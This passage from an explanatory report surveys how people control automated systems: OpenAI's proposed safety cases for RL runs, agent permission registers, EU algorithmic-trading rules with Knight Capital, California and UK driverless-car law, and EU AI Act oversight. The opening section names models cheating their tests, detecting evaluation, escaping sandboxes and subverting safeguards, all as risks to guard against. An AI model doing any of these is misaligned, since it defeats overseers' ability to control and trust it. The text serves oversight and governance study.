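Training is meant to change a model, so a run approved on Monday may be producing a noticeably more capable model by Friday. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

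Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

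In this setting, developers have to argue that the next stretch of training carries an acceptable risk. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say developers should show that training doesn't reward cheating. This involves reviewing the training data, penalising models that exploit their tests, and tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested. Developers should also show that the model can't escape from its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs. They would test this by attacking the sandbox with saved versions of the model from the same run, since a newer version may escape a sandbox that contained an earlier one. Finally, they should show that they would notice misbehaviour in time, which requires live monitoring, an alert that reaches someone on call and automatically pauses the run, and records that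 nobody can alter afterwards.

The guidelines left most of the judging to the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi writes that the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist would approve a run, and that the guidelines also call for dissenting views and an account of the remaining risk. thezvi would give the board and members of the technical staff a veto too. thezvi also argues that an attempt to misbehave should count as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it, because a developer could otherwise present a run with fifty blocked escape attempts as free of incidents.

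The September guidelines covered reinforcement learning but not deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

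OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors that month, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, has six people working inside the company for four months. It will examine, among other claims, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert safeguards and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its published reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The company describes the assessments as "complementing our safety cases", which suggests that the assessors supply evidence and OpenAI still makes the decision.

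*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Because companies are under great pressure to continue, Westover expects unconvincing cases to pass and become a stamp of approval. Westover is criticising a scheme that requires companies to convince outside auditors before deploying a model. OpenAI's proposal applies earlier, during training, but the objection is at least as serious there because OpenAI's own managers give the approval. Westover would prefer rules that need less judgement, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research. Such a ban is easier to check but delays safe models as much as dangerous ones.

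Even an imperfect safety case can help determine when a permission ends. If the argument for continuing a run relies on the claim that the model has no route to the internet, and an agent finds one, the approval no longer has a basis. A developer could list such findings in advance and agree to stop the run if any of them occurs, until someone approves a new argument.

### Instructions that run again

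A scheduled agent can go wrong even if nobody has changed or stopped it. Suppose the manager of the hospital's fracture clinic sets up an agent that every Monday texts patients who have missed an appointment and offers them another. Each Monday is a separate run, but nobody wants to approve 52 of them a year. The manager leaves in March, the clinic moves to another building in May, and the agent keeps sending patients to the old address.

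This is why Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend expiry dates. The rough vendor survey they cite found that only one organisation in five had a process for retiring agents. They propose a register in which every agent has four entries, which for the clinic might look like this:

| Entry | For the clinic's agent | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | The clinic manager | When she leaves, the hospital can see that the agent needs a new owner |
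| Purpose, in one line written by the owner | "Rebook patients who miss a fracture appointment" | Her successor can judge whether the texts still achieve this |
| No more permissions than the purpose needs | Read the clinic's diary and text its patients | The agent can't open medical notes or text anyone else |
| Expiry date | 30 April | The agent stops before the move unless someone renews it |

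They add that the record of what an agent did should come from the system that watches it, never from the agent. They compare the register to a power of attorney, a written document that names who may act for someone else, limits what that person may do and can be revoked. As with a certificate, an expiry date stops an agent only if software checks it, here before each scheduled run.

How often should permissions expire? Suppose each renewal takes an hour of a manager's time, worth £50. About once every two years something happens, such as a move to another building, that makes the instruction wrong. Each such error costs the clinic £300 a month until the next renewal reveals it. If renewals are *T* months apart, an error lasts *T*/2 months on average, so the average cost per month is

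50/*T* + (1/24) × 300 × *T*/2

This comes to £56 with monthly renewal, £35 with quarterly renewal and £79 with yearly renewal. In general, if a renewal costs *c*, errors arise at a rate of *λ* a month and each costs *d* a month, the cheapest interval is

*T*\* = √(2*c*/*λd*)

For the clinic, the best interval is 2.8 months. It would be about nine months if an error cost £30 a month, and about nine days if an error cost £30,000 a month.

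The formula holds only if every renewal reveals any error, which is optimistic. If the hospital has 400 agents, quarterly renewal takes 1,600 hours a year. That is roughly a full-time job, and the person doing it may well start renewing permissions without reading them. If each renewal catches an error only half the time, the average error lasts 1.5*T*, or four and a half months. Careful renewal every six months would cut that to three months with half as many renewals. So the hospital would do better to set short expiry dates for the few agents that could do serious harm and longer ones for the rest. It could also review an agent as soon as its owner leaves or the clinic moves.

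Expiry can cause harm too. If nobody renews the permission for the clinic's agent, some patients will miss a text, but the hospital can't simply let an agent that orders blood for the operating theatres stop. The hospital could warn the agent's owner a month beforehand, and the owner's manager as well in case the owner has left, and name someone to place the orders by hand if the permission lapses.

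## How do the rules for automated trading and driving combine the three senses?

Computers have traded shares and driven cars for years, often too fast or too far away for a person to approve each move. Regulators in both fields have had to combine permission, automatic limits and the ability to intervene.

In algorithmic trading, a computer decides at least one feature of an order to buy or sell, such as its timing, price or quantity. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national financial regulators, calls professional trading without algorithms an exception. The rules apply even if a trader approves every order, because the algorithm has still chosen the price or quantity.

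### One order under the European rules

The main European rules are in Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018. According to *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II*, an interview study, regulators lack the resources to examine every firm's systems fully, so the rules rely on the firms' own managers and control staff. The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publishes the current text as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). These are the most important articles for control:

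| Article | What the firm must do | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Have a person designated by senior management authorise each deployment or substantial update | Procedural authorisation |
| 8 | Before deployment, set limits on the number of financial instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the positions and the number of trading venues | Procedural authorisation (scope) |
| 11 | Have a designated person review each material change to the live trading environment beforehand | Procedural authorisation |
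| 12 | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Real-time command |
| 15 | Automatically block orders that break limits on price, value or volume, and cap the number of messages | Guaranteed enforcement |
| 16 | Monitor all algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds | Oversight, which supports real-time command |

Suppose a pension fund asks a London broker to buy 200,000 shares in a brewery at about £5 each. A single order of that size would push up the price, so the broker's algorithm sends 400 orders for 500 shares instead. A designated person had to authorise the algorithm before the broker first used it. For each material change to the software, the broker must also record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

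While the algorithm runs, automatic checks compare each order with the limits. If the current price is £5 and the broker allows prices up to 5 per cent above it, the algorithm can't bid more than £5.25. A throttle counts how many times the algorithm has repeated its strategy. After a number of repetitions the broker set in advance, the throttle disables the system until a designated member of staff re-enables it. This combines an automatic stop with a rule about who may restart the system.

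The trader in charge and an independent risk-control function both monitor the orders. If either sees something wrong, the broker must be able to use what RTS 6 calls its "kill functionality", which cancels orders waiting at the exchange but doesn't undo completed trades. If 300 of the 400 orders have gone through by then, the broker has already bought 150,000 shares. If that was a mistake, somebody has to sell them, possibly at a loss. The broker must also be able to shut the algorithm down without disrupting the market.

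RTS 6 sets few numerical requirements. Besides the five-second deadline for alerts, it requires an annual stress test at twice the highest volumes of messages and trades from the previous six months. But each firm chooses its own limits on price and size, so a firm could allow prices 50 per cent above the market, and its price check would almost never block anything. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* lists generous limits among the greatest threats to the controls.

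Article 5 also requires firms to have testing methods that ensure an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". This standard is too vague to check automatically, so the firm has to judge whether the algorithm meets it before deployment, in a test environment separate from the live market.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, described what can happen without such controls in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, as the broker's algorithm does with the brewery shares.

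In July 2012 Knight set out to install new code on the router's eight servers so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that signalled to Power Peg that a parent order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

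On 1 August, orders carrying the reused flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. The function no longer registered when a customer order had been filled, so it kept sending child orders. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold, and lost more than $460 million.

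Knight lacked adequate control in all three senses. It had no written procedure for deploying code to this router and did not require a second technician to review the work. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server. Approving the new code would not have helped on its own, because seven servers ran it correctly, and somebody still needed to check that every server was running the approved version.

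Knight also had no automatic limit that would have stopped the router. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to any control that could block orders. At the average pace of that morning, the positions grew by about $2.5 million a second:

$6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second

An automatic stop at $2 million would therefore have acted after about a second. This estimate is rough, because the pace varied and the account also held other positions, but the error is probably small compared with the gap between one second and 45 minutes. Even an alert with a five-second delay, the maximum that RTS 6 now allows, would have come after about 7,400 trades.

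Real-time command failed after people had noticed the problem. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when volumes were high. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology staff looked for the cause while the router went on trading, although they could have stopped it without knowing the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

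They might also have found the fault before the market opened. From 8.01 that morning, 89 minutes before the opening, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight was already subject to an SEC rule that required controls to prevent erroneous orders and an annual certificate from the chief executive. The certificate he signed in March 2012 stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied, although the SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake. Knight's first review had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the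 findings (SEC, 2013).

### How well do the trading controls work now?

After a flash crash (a sudden collapse in prices) hit Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. ESMA reports in its 2026 briefing that most firms had built these controls into their trading and risk management, but that implementation and governance were "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA does not report how many firms fell short, so readers can't tell how common serious weaknesses were.

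The briefing distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block stops an order that breaks a limit, and traders can't change or avoid the limit by themselves. ESMA doesn't count a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it, even if it stops the order temporarily. A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold and lets her continue. ESMA recommends requiring an active step first, such as re-entering the order's details. This might reduce the habit of approving warnings without reading them, though retyping can become a habit too.

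ESMA also expects firms to check the total, not just each small order. Suppose the London broker permits no order above 1,000 shares, and its algorithm miscounts the brewery shares it has bought. It could send 4,000 orders for 500 shares each, ten times as many shares as the pension fund wanted, without breaking the limit. A check on the running total would stop it after 400 orders. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it.

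Neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the EU directive behind it, specifically addresses AI. In its non-binding briefing, ESMA asks firms to consider the risks from AI-generated trading signals when they design their pre-trade controls, and to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It suggests retesting an algorithm after anyone retrains or modifies a machine-learning component, and warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The EU AI Act does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, although the EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year.

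The interview study suggests why these expectations may be hard to meet. It draws on interviews with 19 people who worked for or with UK investment firms in 2021. One compliance specialist admitted that he couldn't read code, and another interviewee explained that machine-learning decisions can be too complex to leave a clear audit trail. At some firms the "kill switch" was a chain of people who would intervene, while at others it was part of the trading software. One interviewee thought his firm didn't need a kill switch because it wasn't trading with its own money.

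None of the interviewees discussed who had access to the kill switch. *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II* suggests that they may never have used one, even in a test, but notes that they may just have been reluctant to talk about it. The sample came from the author's professional network, so it can't show how common these problems are. It also predates ESMA's briefing by almost five years.

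### Permits and commands on California's roads

In California, companies need a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to deploy driverless cars on public roads. The DMV can keep a fleet off the road by withholding the permit, but the permit doesn't let it direct a car in traffic, such as by steering it around a fire engine.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is usually a safe response to a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing because it considered the cars unsafe for public operation and found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

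The suspension came 22 days after the collision, too late to help the pedestrian, but it could prevent similar accidents. Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver ready to take over. The DMV would lift the suspension only if Cruise met the department's requirements, so the company couldn't decide by itself when the cars were safe again.

A California law signed in 2024, AB 1777, added commands that emergency services can use during an incident. Dai Bieu Nhan Dan's *California governor signs into law rule on autonomous vehicle violations* reports that the assemblyman who proposed it called it a direct response to incidents in San Francisco, including cars that obstructed fire engines, drove into crime scenes or dragged a pedestrian. Under the law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), an emergency official can send a company a "geofencing message" that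 identifies an area its cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass that instruction to its fleet. The rule took effect on 1 July 2026.

The deadline applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure. A car travelling at 25 miles an hour covers more than three-quarters of a mile in two minutes, so it could reach a fire before the company has to send the instruction. The DMV changed its definition of an area to avoid after commenters objected that the draft went further than the law, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The new wording requires the company to "issue direction to its fleet".

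If a car enters the area anyway, the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The official's message is therefore a real-time command, and the company has a reason to obey it because its permit is at risk. Once the cars receive the boundary, their software can also enforce it by not planning routes through the area, but this depends on somebody drawing the boundary correctly and sending it in time.

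Companies must also answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. If a car has an override system for someone physically present, police officers and firefighters must have access to it too. The DMV may not renew, reinstate or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it complies with these requirements. A company therefore needs a working means of real-time command to keep its authorisation.

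The DMV's 2026 regulations make permission more gradual. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to deploy, and its cars must cover 50,000 miles at each stage. Even 50,000 miles without a serious failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that such failures happen less than about once in 17,000 miles. Mileage alone is therefore weak evidence of safety, so the safety case, which the company must also describe, matters a great deal. But the DMV asks the company to explain how its evidence supports that case, not to submit all of the evidence.

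The DMV has also stopped requiring companies to report every time a test driver or the car switches off self-driving mode. It found that these reports included routine and precautionary interventions and gave little information about safety. Companies now report cases in which a driver takes over because a failure prevents the system from driving reliably. After a problem, the DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet or where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive, so the DMV doesn't have to choose between a full suspension and doing nothing.

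### Who controls a car in British law?

The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines control of a vehicle as control of its motion. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately if needed. A car is therefore not travelling autonomously if a safety driver is watching the road, ready to brake, even if she never touches the pedal.

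The Act deals with permission separately. The government can authorise a vehicle for automated use if the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally in the intended places and circumstances. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually expected to be the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. If nobody on board can take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. A taxi company that buys an authorised car therefore still needs a licensed operator to run it without anyone inside who can take over.

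Some authorised cars will have a "user-in-charge", a person who could drive but isn't driving. She is not normally liable for how the car drives itself. The car can signal her to take over, and she becomes responsible for the driving when the time allowed for doing so ends. That period resembles an intervention window, but it determines who is legally responsible, not whether anyone can still prevent harm. A user-in-charge who has been asleep may become responsible for the car before she understands what is happening around it.

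The Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for the standard of careful and competent human drivers. Officials can apply that standard when they authorise a vehicle and when they investigate an accident. In 2025 the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well the division of responsibility works.

### What carries over to AI agents?

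Suppose a tour operator wants an AI agent to rebook customers when airlines cancel their flights. Many of the trading rules would transfer directly. A named manager could authorise each version of the agent, and software could block any new ticket above £400. After 200 bookings in a day, the software could disable the agent until the manager re-enabled it.

The tour operator could also limit the total, as ESMA recommends for split orders. If an airline cancels a flight booked for 180 customers, the agent should need to buy no more than 180 new tickets, for at most £72,000. An agent that mistakenly books some customers twice might never break the £400 limit, but a check on the total would eventually stop it. Every booking should carry a label that identifies the agent and the manager responsible, just as RTS 6 requires firms to know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came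 from.

ESMA advises that a trading firm should be able to monitor, suspend or terminate an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. This advice is especially relevant to companies that rent their agents. The tour operator could control the booking system's passwords itself, so that it can cancel the agent's access. It could also copy California's approach and renew the agent's permission only if somebody has recently shown that the stop works. A demonstration would be better than a certificate like California's, since Knight's chief executive also signed a certificate.

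Other parts of the job are harder to control this way. An order for shares has separate fields for price and quantity, and a car has a position on a map. The agent's email to a hotel has no field for whether it promises to pay for an empty room. Software can count the emails and check the addresses, but it has to interpret the text to recognise a promise, and it will sometimes be wrong.

A trading firm can also put its checks at the point where orders leave for the exchange. The exchange has its own controls, including circuit breakers that suspend trading. An agent with email, a web browser and the ability to write code has many more ways to act. If the booking system blocks a £600 ticket, the agent can tell the customer to buy it herself and send the company the bill. A broker can cancel orders still waiting at the exchange, but most emails leave immediately. The tour operator could hold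 every email for ten minutes so that somebody can cancel it, but a customer at the check-in desk may need the answer sooner.

Testing also reveals less about a general-purpose agent than about a car. Test drivers can take a car through the streets and weather in which it will work, and a permit can exclude the rest. A general-purpose agent may receive a request that nobody considered during testing, such as getting a customer's dog home on a different airline. The tour operator can make its agent more like a trading algorithm by letting it act only through a form with fields for the passenger, the flight and the price. Its staff would then have to write to the hotels and arrange the dog's travel themselves.

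## What do AI laws and standards require when they ask for human oversight?

The rules for trading and driving each cover one kind of machine, but the EU AI Act of 2024 covers software for marking exams, ranking job applicants, assessing asylum claims and regulating the pressure in gas mains. Its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and Annex I lists laws on products, such as medical devices and lifts, whose AI components can be high-risk. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

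Suppose a supermarket chain buys a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. A recruiter invites the top 50 to an interview, and that evening the program emails a rejection to everyone else.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that these include requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. The recruiter is therefore one of several safeguards,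 and having her oversee the program doesn't excuse it for ranking people badly.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, it could give the hiring program a pause button and instruct the supermarket to read a sample of the rejections before sending them.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must allow its overseers to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. These oversight abilities give the recruiter information but no power over the program. She may know that it marks down applicants who took time off to raise children and still be unable to stop it from doing so.

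The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The provider can put a warning on every screen, but the supermarket decides whether the recruiter has to check 200 applications before lunch. An inspector can easily confirm that the warning is there, but it is much harder to establish whether the recruiter is aware of her own bias, or whether being aware of it makes her more careful.

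The next clause is the first to require real-time command. An overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. If the program puts a good applicant in 300th place, the recruiter can invite him anyway. She can also reverse a rejection after the program has sent it, but by then he may have accepted another job.

Finally, an overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This is real-time command over the whole system. The provider has to work out what a safe state is. For the hiring program, it might mean that the program sends no more rejections and keeps every application it has received.

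Article 14 adds a requirement for remote biometric identification, which compares faces or other features captured at a distance with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it, which puts those people in the loop. Suppose a concert arena checks 50,000 visitors against a list of people it has banned, and the system wrongly identifies one visitor in 10,000. The arena may not turn away any of the five people wrongly flagged unless both checkers confirm the match. Separate confirmation is important because the second check adds much less if the second checker copies the first.

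EU or national law can waive the second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider that check disproportionate. The waiver can therefore apply where a mistaken identification could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### Permission to search for a face

Article 5 of the Act bans police from using remote biometric identification live in public places, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires a judge or an independent administrative authority to authorise each use in advance. Either may agree only if the use is necessary and proportionate, and limited in time, place and the people sought. This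 is a strict form of procedural authorisation, because the permission covers a single use and not the system in general.

In an emergency, the police can start using the system before they request authorisation, but they must request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. Article 5 sets no deadline for the judge's decision. Suppose a child disappears from a railway station and the police switch the system on. If they request authorisation 24 hours later and the judge refuses it 16 hours after that, the cameras will have scanned passengers for 40 hours. After a refusal, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and results, but they may already have followed someone the system misidentified.

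Article 5 also comes closer than any other part of the Act to requiring guaranteed enforcement. In 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a general image generator if users could foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material from it, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards that "reliably prevent" this.

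The recitals, which explain a law's purpose, show that a safeguard can work "reliably" and still sometimes fail. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A filter that blocks 99.9 per cent of a million attempts still lets 1,000 through. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report, which would be unnecessary if the filter never failed.

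### What the deployer has to do

Article 14 requires the provider to supply a stop button, but it doesn't require anyone to press it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the supermarket, as the deployer, must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Authority" here comes close to stop authority. If the recruiter's manager has forbidden her to delay the rejections, she lacks the authority that Article 26 requires, even though she has a stop button.

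The supermarket must also monitor the program. If it has reason to believe that using the program as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must keep any of the program's logs that it controls for at least six months.

Other parts of Article 26 concern permission to use a system. If the Act requires a high-risk system to be registered, a public authority may not use it after finding that it is missing from the EU's database. Police who use biometric identification to search recorded footage for a suspect must request authorisation from a judge or administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence. If authorisation is refused, the police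 must stop the search and delete the personal data, as they must when authorisation for a live search is refused.

### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. An amending regulation postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The delay did not affect the rules on live police searches, which have applied since February 2025.

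Some systems will be exempt from Article 14 for longer. If the provider lawfully sells the first copy of its hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same program without complying until it significantly changes the design. This gives the provider a reason to leave the old design alone, even if a new one would be safer.

The European Union justified the delay partly on the grounds that harmonised standards were late. These are European technical standards drawn up at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirements of the Act. In July 2026 the EU still described the standards for high-risk systems as delayed. It told the Commission to ensure that standards or other guidance would be ready in time, but the new dates are fixed, so the duties could start before the standards are ready.

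### What counts as effective?

Until the standards arrive, providers have to work out for themselves how quickly a system must stop. Article 14 gives no figure, whereas the European trading rules require alerts within five seconds. If the hiring program sends 20 rejections a minute and takes five minutes to halt, it will send another 100 after the recruiter presses the button. Article 14 doesn't establish whether that is acceptable.

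The Act doesn't require overseers to pass an exam or hold a certificate either, so the supermarket is the first to judge whether its own recruiter is competent. An authority can disagree, but probably only after something has gone wrong. The 2026 amendment kept the duty to choose competent overseers but weakened a separate duty on staff training. Companies used to have to do their best to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. They now have to support the development of that understanding, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level.

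The word "effectively" is harder still. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions, and contrasts it with a procedural formality. A company can test whether oversight does this. Suppose the hiring program makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 applications, according to experienced recruiters who later read them all. The overseer changes 60 of its decisions. If she corrects 40 mistakes and makes 20 new ones, the total falls to 80, and her oversight is effective. If she corrects 20 and makes 40 new ones, the total rises to 120. She is equally active in both cases, so counting her overrides doesn't show whether she improved the decisions. The test takes a lot of work because somebody has to read all 1,000 applications, and experienced recruiters may disagree about who deserved an interview.

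Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholars, warns that the Act assumes overseers will be almost superhuman. They have to monitor a complex system, detect its faults, interpret its output, intervene and decide when to stop it, although research shows that people easily slip into approving output without checking it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had a much narrower task and still approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

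### The "empty procedural shell"

Human oversight appeals to lawmakers because it is easy to introduce and observe. Before the AI Act existed, Koulu (2020) warned in *Proceduralizing control and discretion* that oversight can therefore become a value in itself, an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights.

Koulu writes about legal decisions, such as whether someone receives a benefit or refugee status. The law gives judges and officials discretion so that they can apply general rules sensibly to unusual cases. It also gives people a chance to be heard by another human being. When an official becomes the overseer of a program, people may lose both benefits, even though her name remains on the decision. Suppose a benefits office cuts a caseworker's time with each claim from 40 minutes to four, in which she is meant to confirm the program's recommendation.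 She can still override it, but she no longer has time to phone the claimant and ask why his income fell in March. Koulu cites Antoinette Rouvroy's suggestion that court procedures that seem inefficient may create the pauses in which people exercise discretion. If so, an automated system can weaken human judgement by saving time, even if people keep the right to override it.

This is a strong objection to any law that counts a human's presence as a safeguard. Article 14 requires more than presence, since it lists what the person must be able to do, and Article 26 adds competence and authority. But neither article requires evidence that overseers have ever improved a decision, so a company could meet most of the list by providing a manual, a day of training and a stop button.

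More specific rules would have problems of their own. A requirement to stop within ten seconds would be pointless for a program that ranks applicants once a week, and might be far too slow for one that regulates gas pressure. Article 14 instead requires measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, which makes sense because a supermarket with 300 recruiters has more options than a village school. People can also comply with numerical rules without exercising real oversight. If the law required the recruiter to spend two minutes on each application, she could leave it open on her screen without reading it.

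Companies can make specific commitments even if the legal duty is general. A provider already has to identify its oversight measures before it sells a system. It could also state how quickly the stop button works and how long the deployer has before a wrong output does harm. An inspector could then time the stop. This would not solve the problem for Koulu's caseworker, who needs more time rather more than she needs a faster button.

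### Controllability as a technical standard

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), also known as TS 8200, describes the technical side in more detail. It is a voluntary specification for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of compliance.

Under TS 8200, a system is controllable if it can represent its state to a controller and can accept and execute the controller's instructions, which move it into another state. The hiring program might have the states "ranking", "waiting for review", "sending rejections" and "paused". The recruiter needs to see which state it is in, and pressing "pause" has to move it from "sending rejections" to "paused". The specification recommends that each state last long enough for somebody to test it. According to the specification,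 however, nobody can determine all the outputs of a deep-learning model in advance, so such a system may always have states that its designers have not identified.

It also defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system can't receive or carry out a feasible instruction. A broken network connection or too little memory to respond can put a system in this state, even if it has no bad intentions and makes no bad decisions.

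TS 8200 also describes the transfer of control from one controller to another. It divides the transfer into engagement, in which the new controller takes over the system's control points, and disengagement, in which the old one releases them. A control point is any part of the system where a controller can apply an instruction, such as a switch or a software function. Taking over a control point is separate from using it. For example, a recruiter who receives the password to the pause button has control of the button before pressing it.

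A transfer takes time and energy and affects other people. Suppose the supermarket suspends its program and hands 600 waiting applications to its recruiters, who need ten minutes for each. That is 100 hours of work, or 20 hours each for five recruiters who do nothing else. Some of the best applicants may take other jobs in the meantime. A company that calculates this beforehand can keep enough recruiters available. If it learns this only on the day, it will be tempted to leave the faulty program running.

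Under TS 8200, organisations should test whether control works, including the transfer of control. The standard distinguishes verification from validation and includes retrospective validation. Tests can be functional or non-functional. For the hiring program, a functional test might check that "pause" stops the rejections, and a non-functional test might check that it still stops them within a few seconds when 5,000 applications arrive at once. A recruiter could take part in both tests so the company learns how long she needs as well as how fast the software is.

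These requirements would fill only the technical part of the gap in Article 14. ISO/IEC describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. The controller in TS 8200 can be a person or another external agent, such as a second program, and the specification doesn't determine who should be in charge. It also notes that ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, uses "control" differently, to mean an organisation's ability to influence or restrict risky activities. A supplier and its customer could therefore each cite an ISO/IEC document on control and mean different things.

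### Control over updates, markets and paperwork

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive uses another meaning. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The Directive's recitals, reproduced by Lexaris, treat software as a product however the customer receives it, and treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

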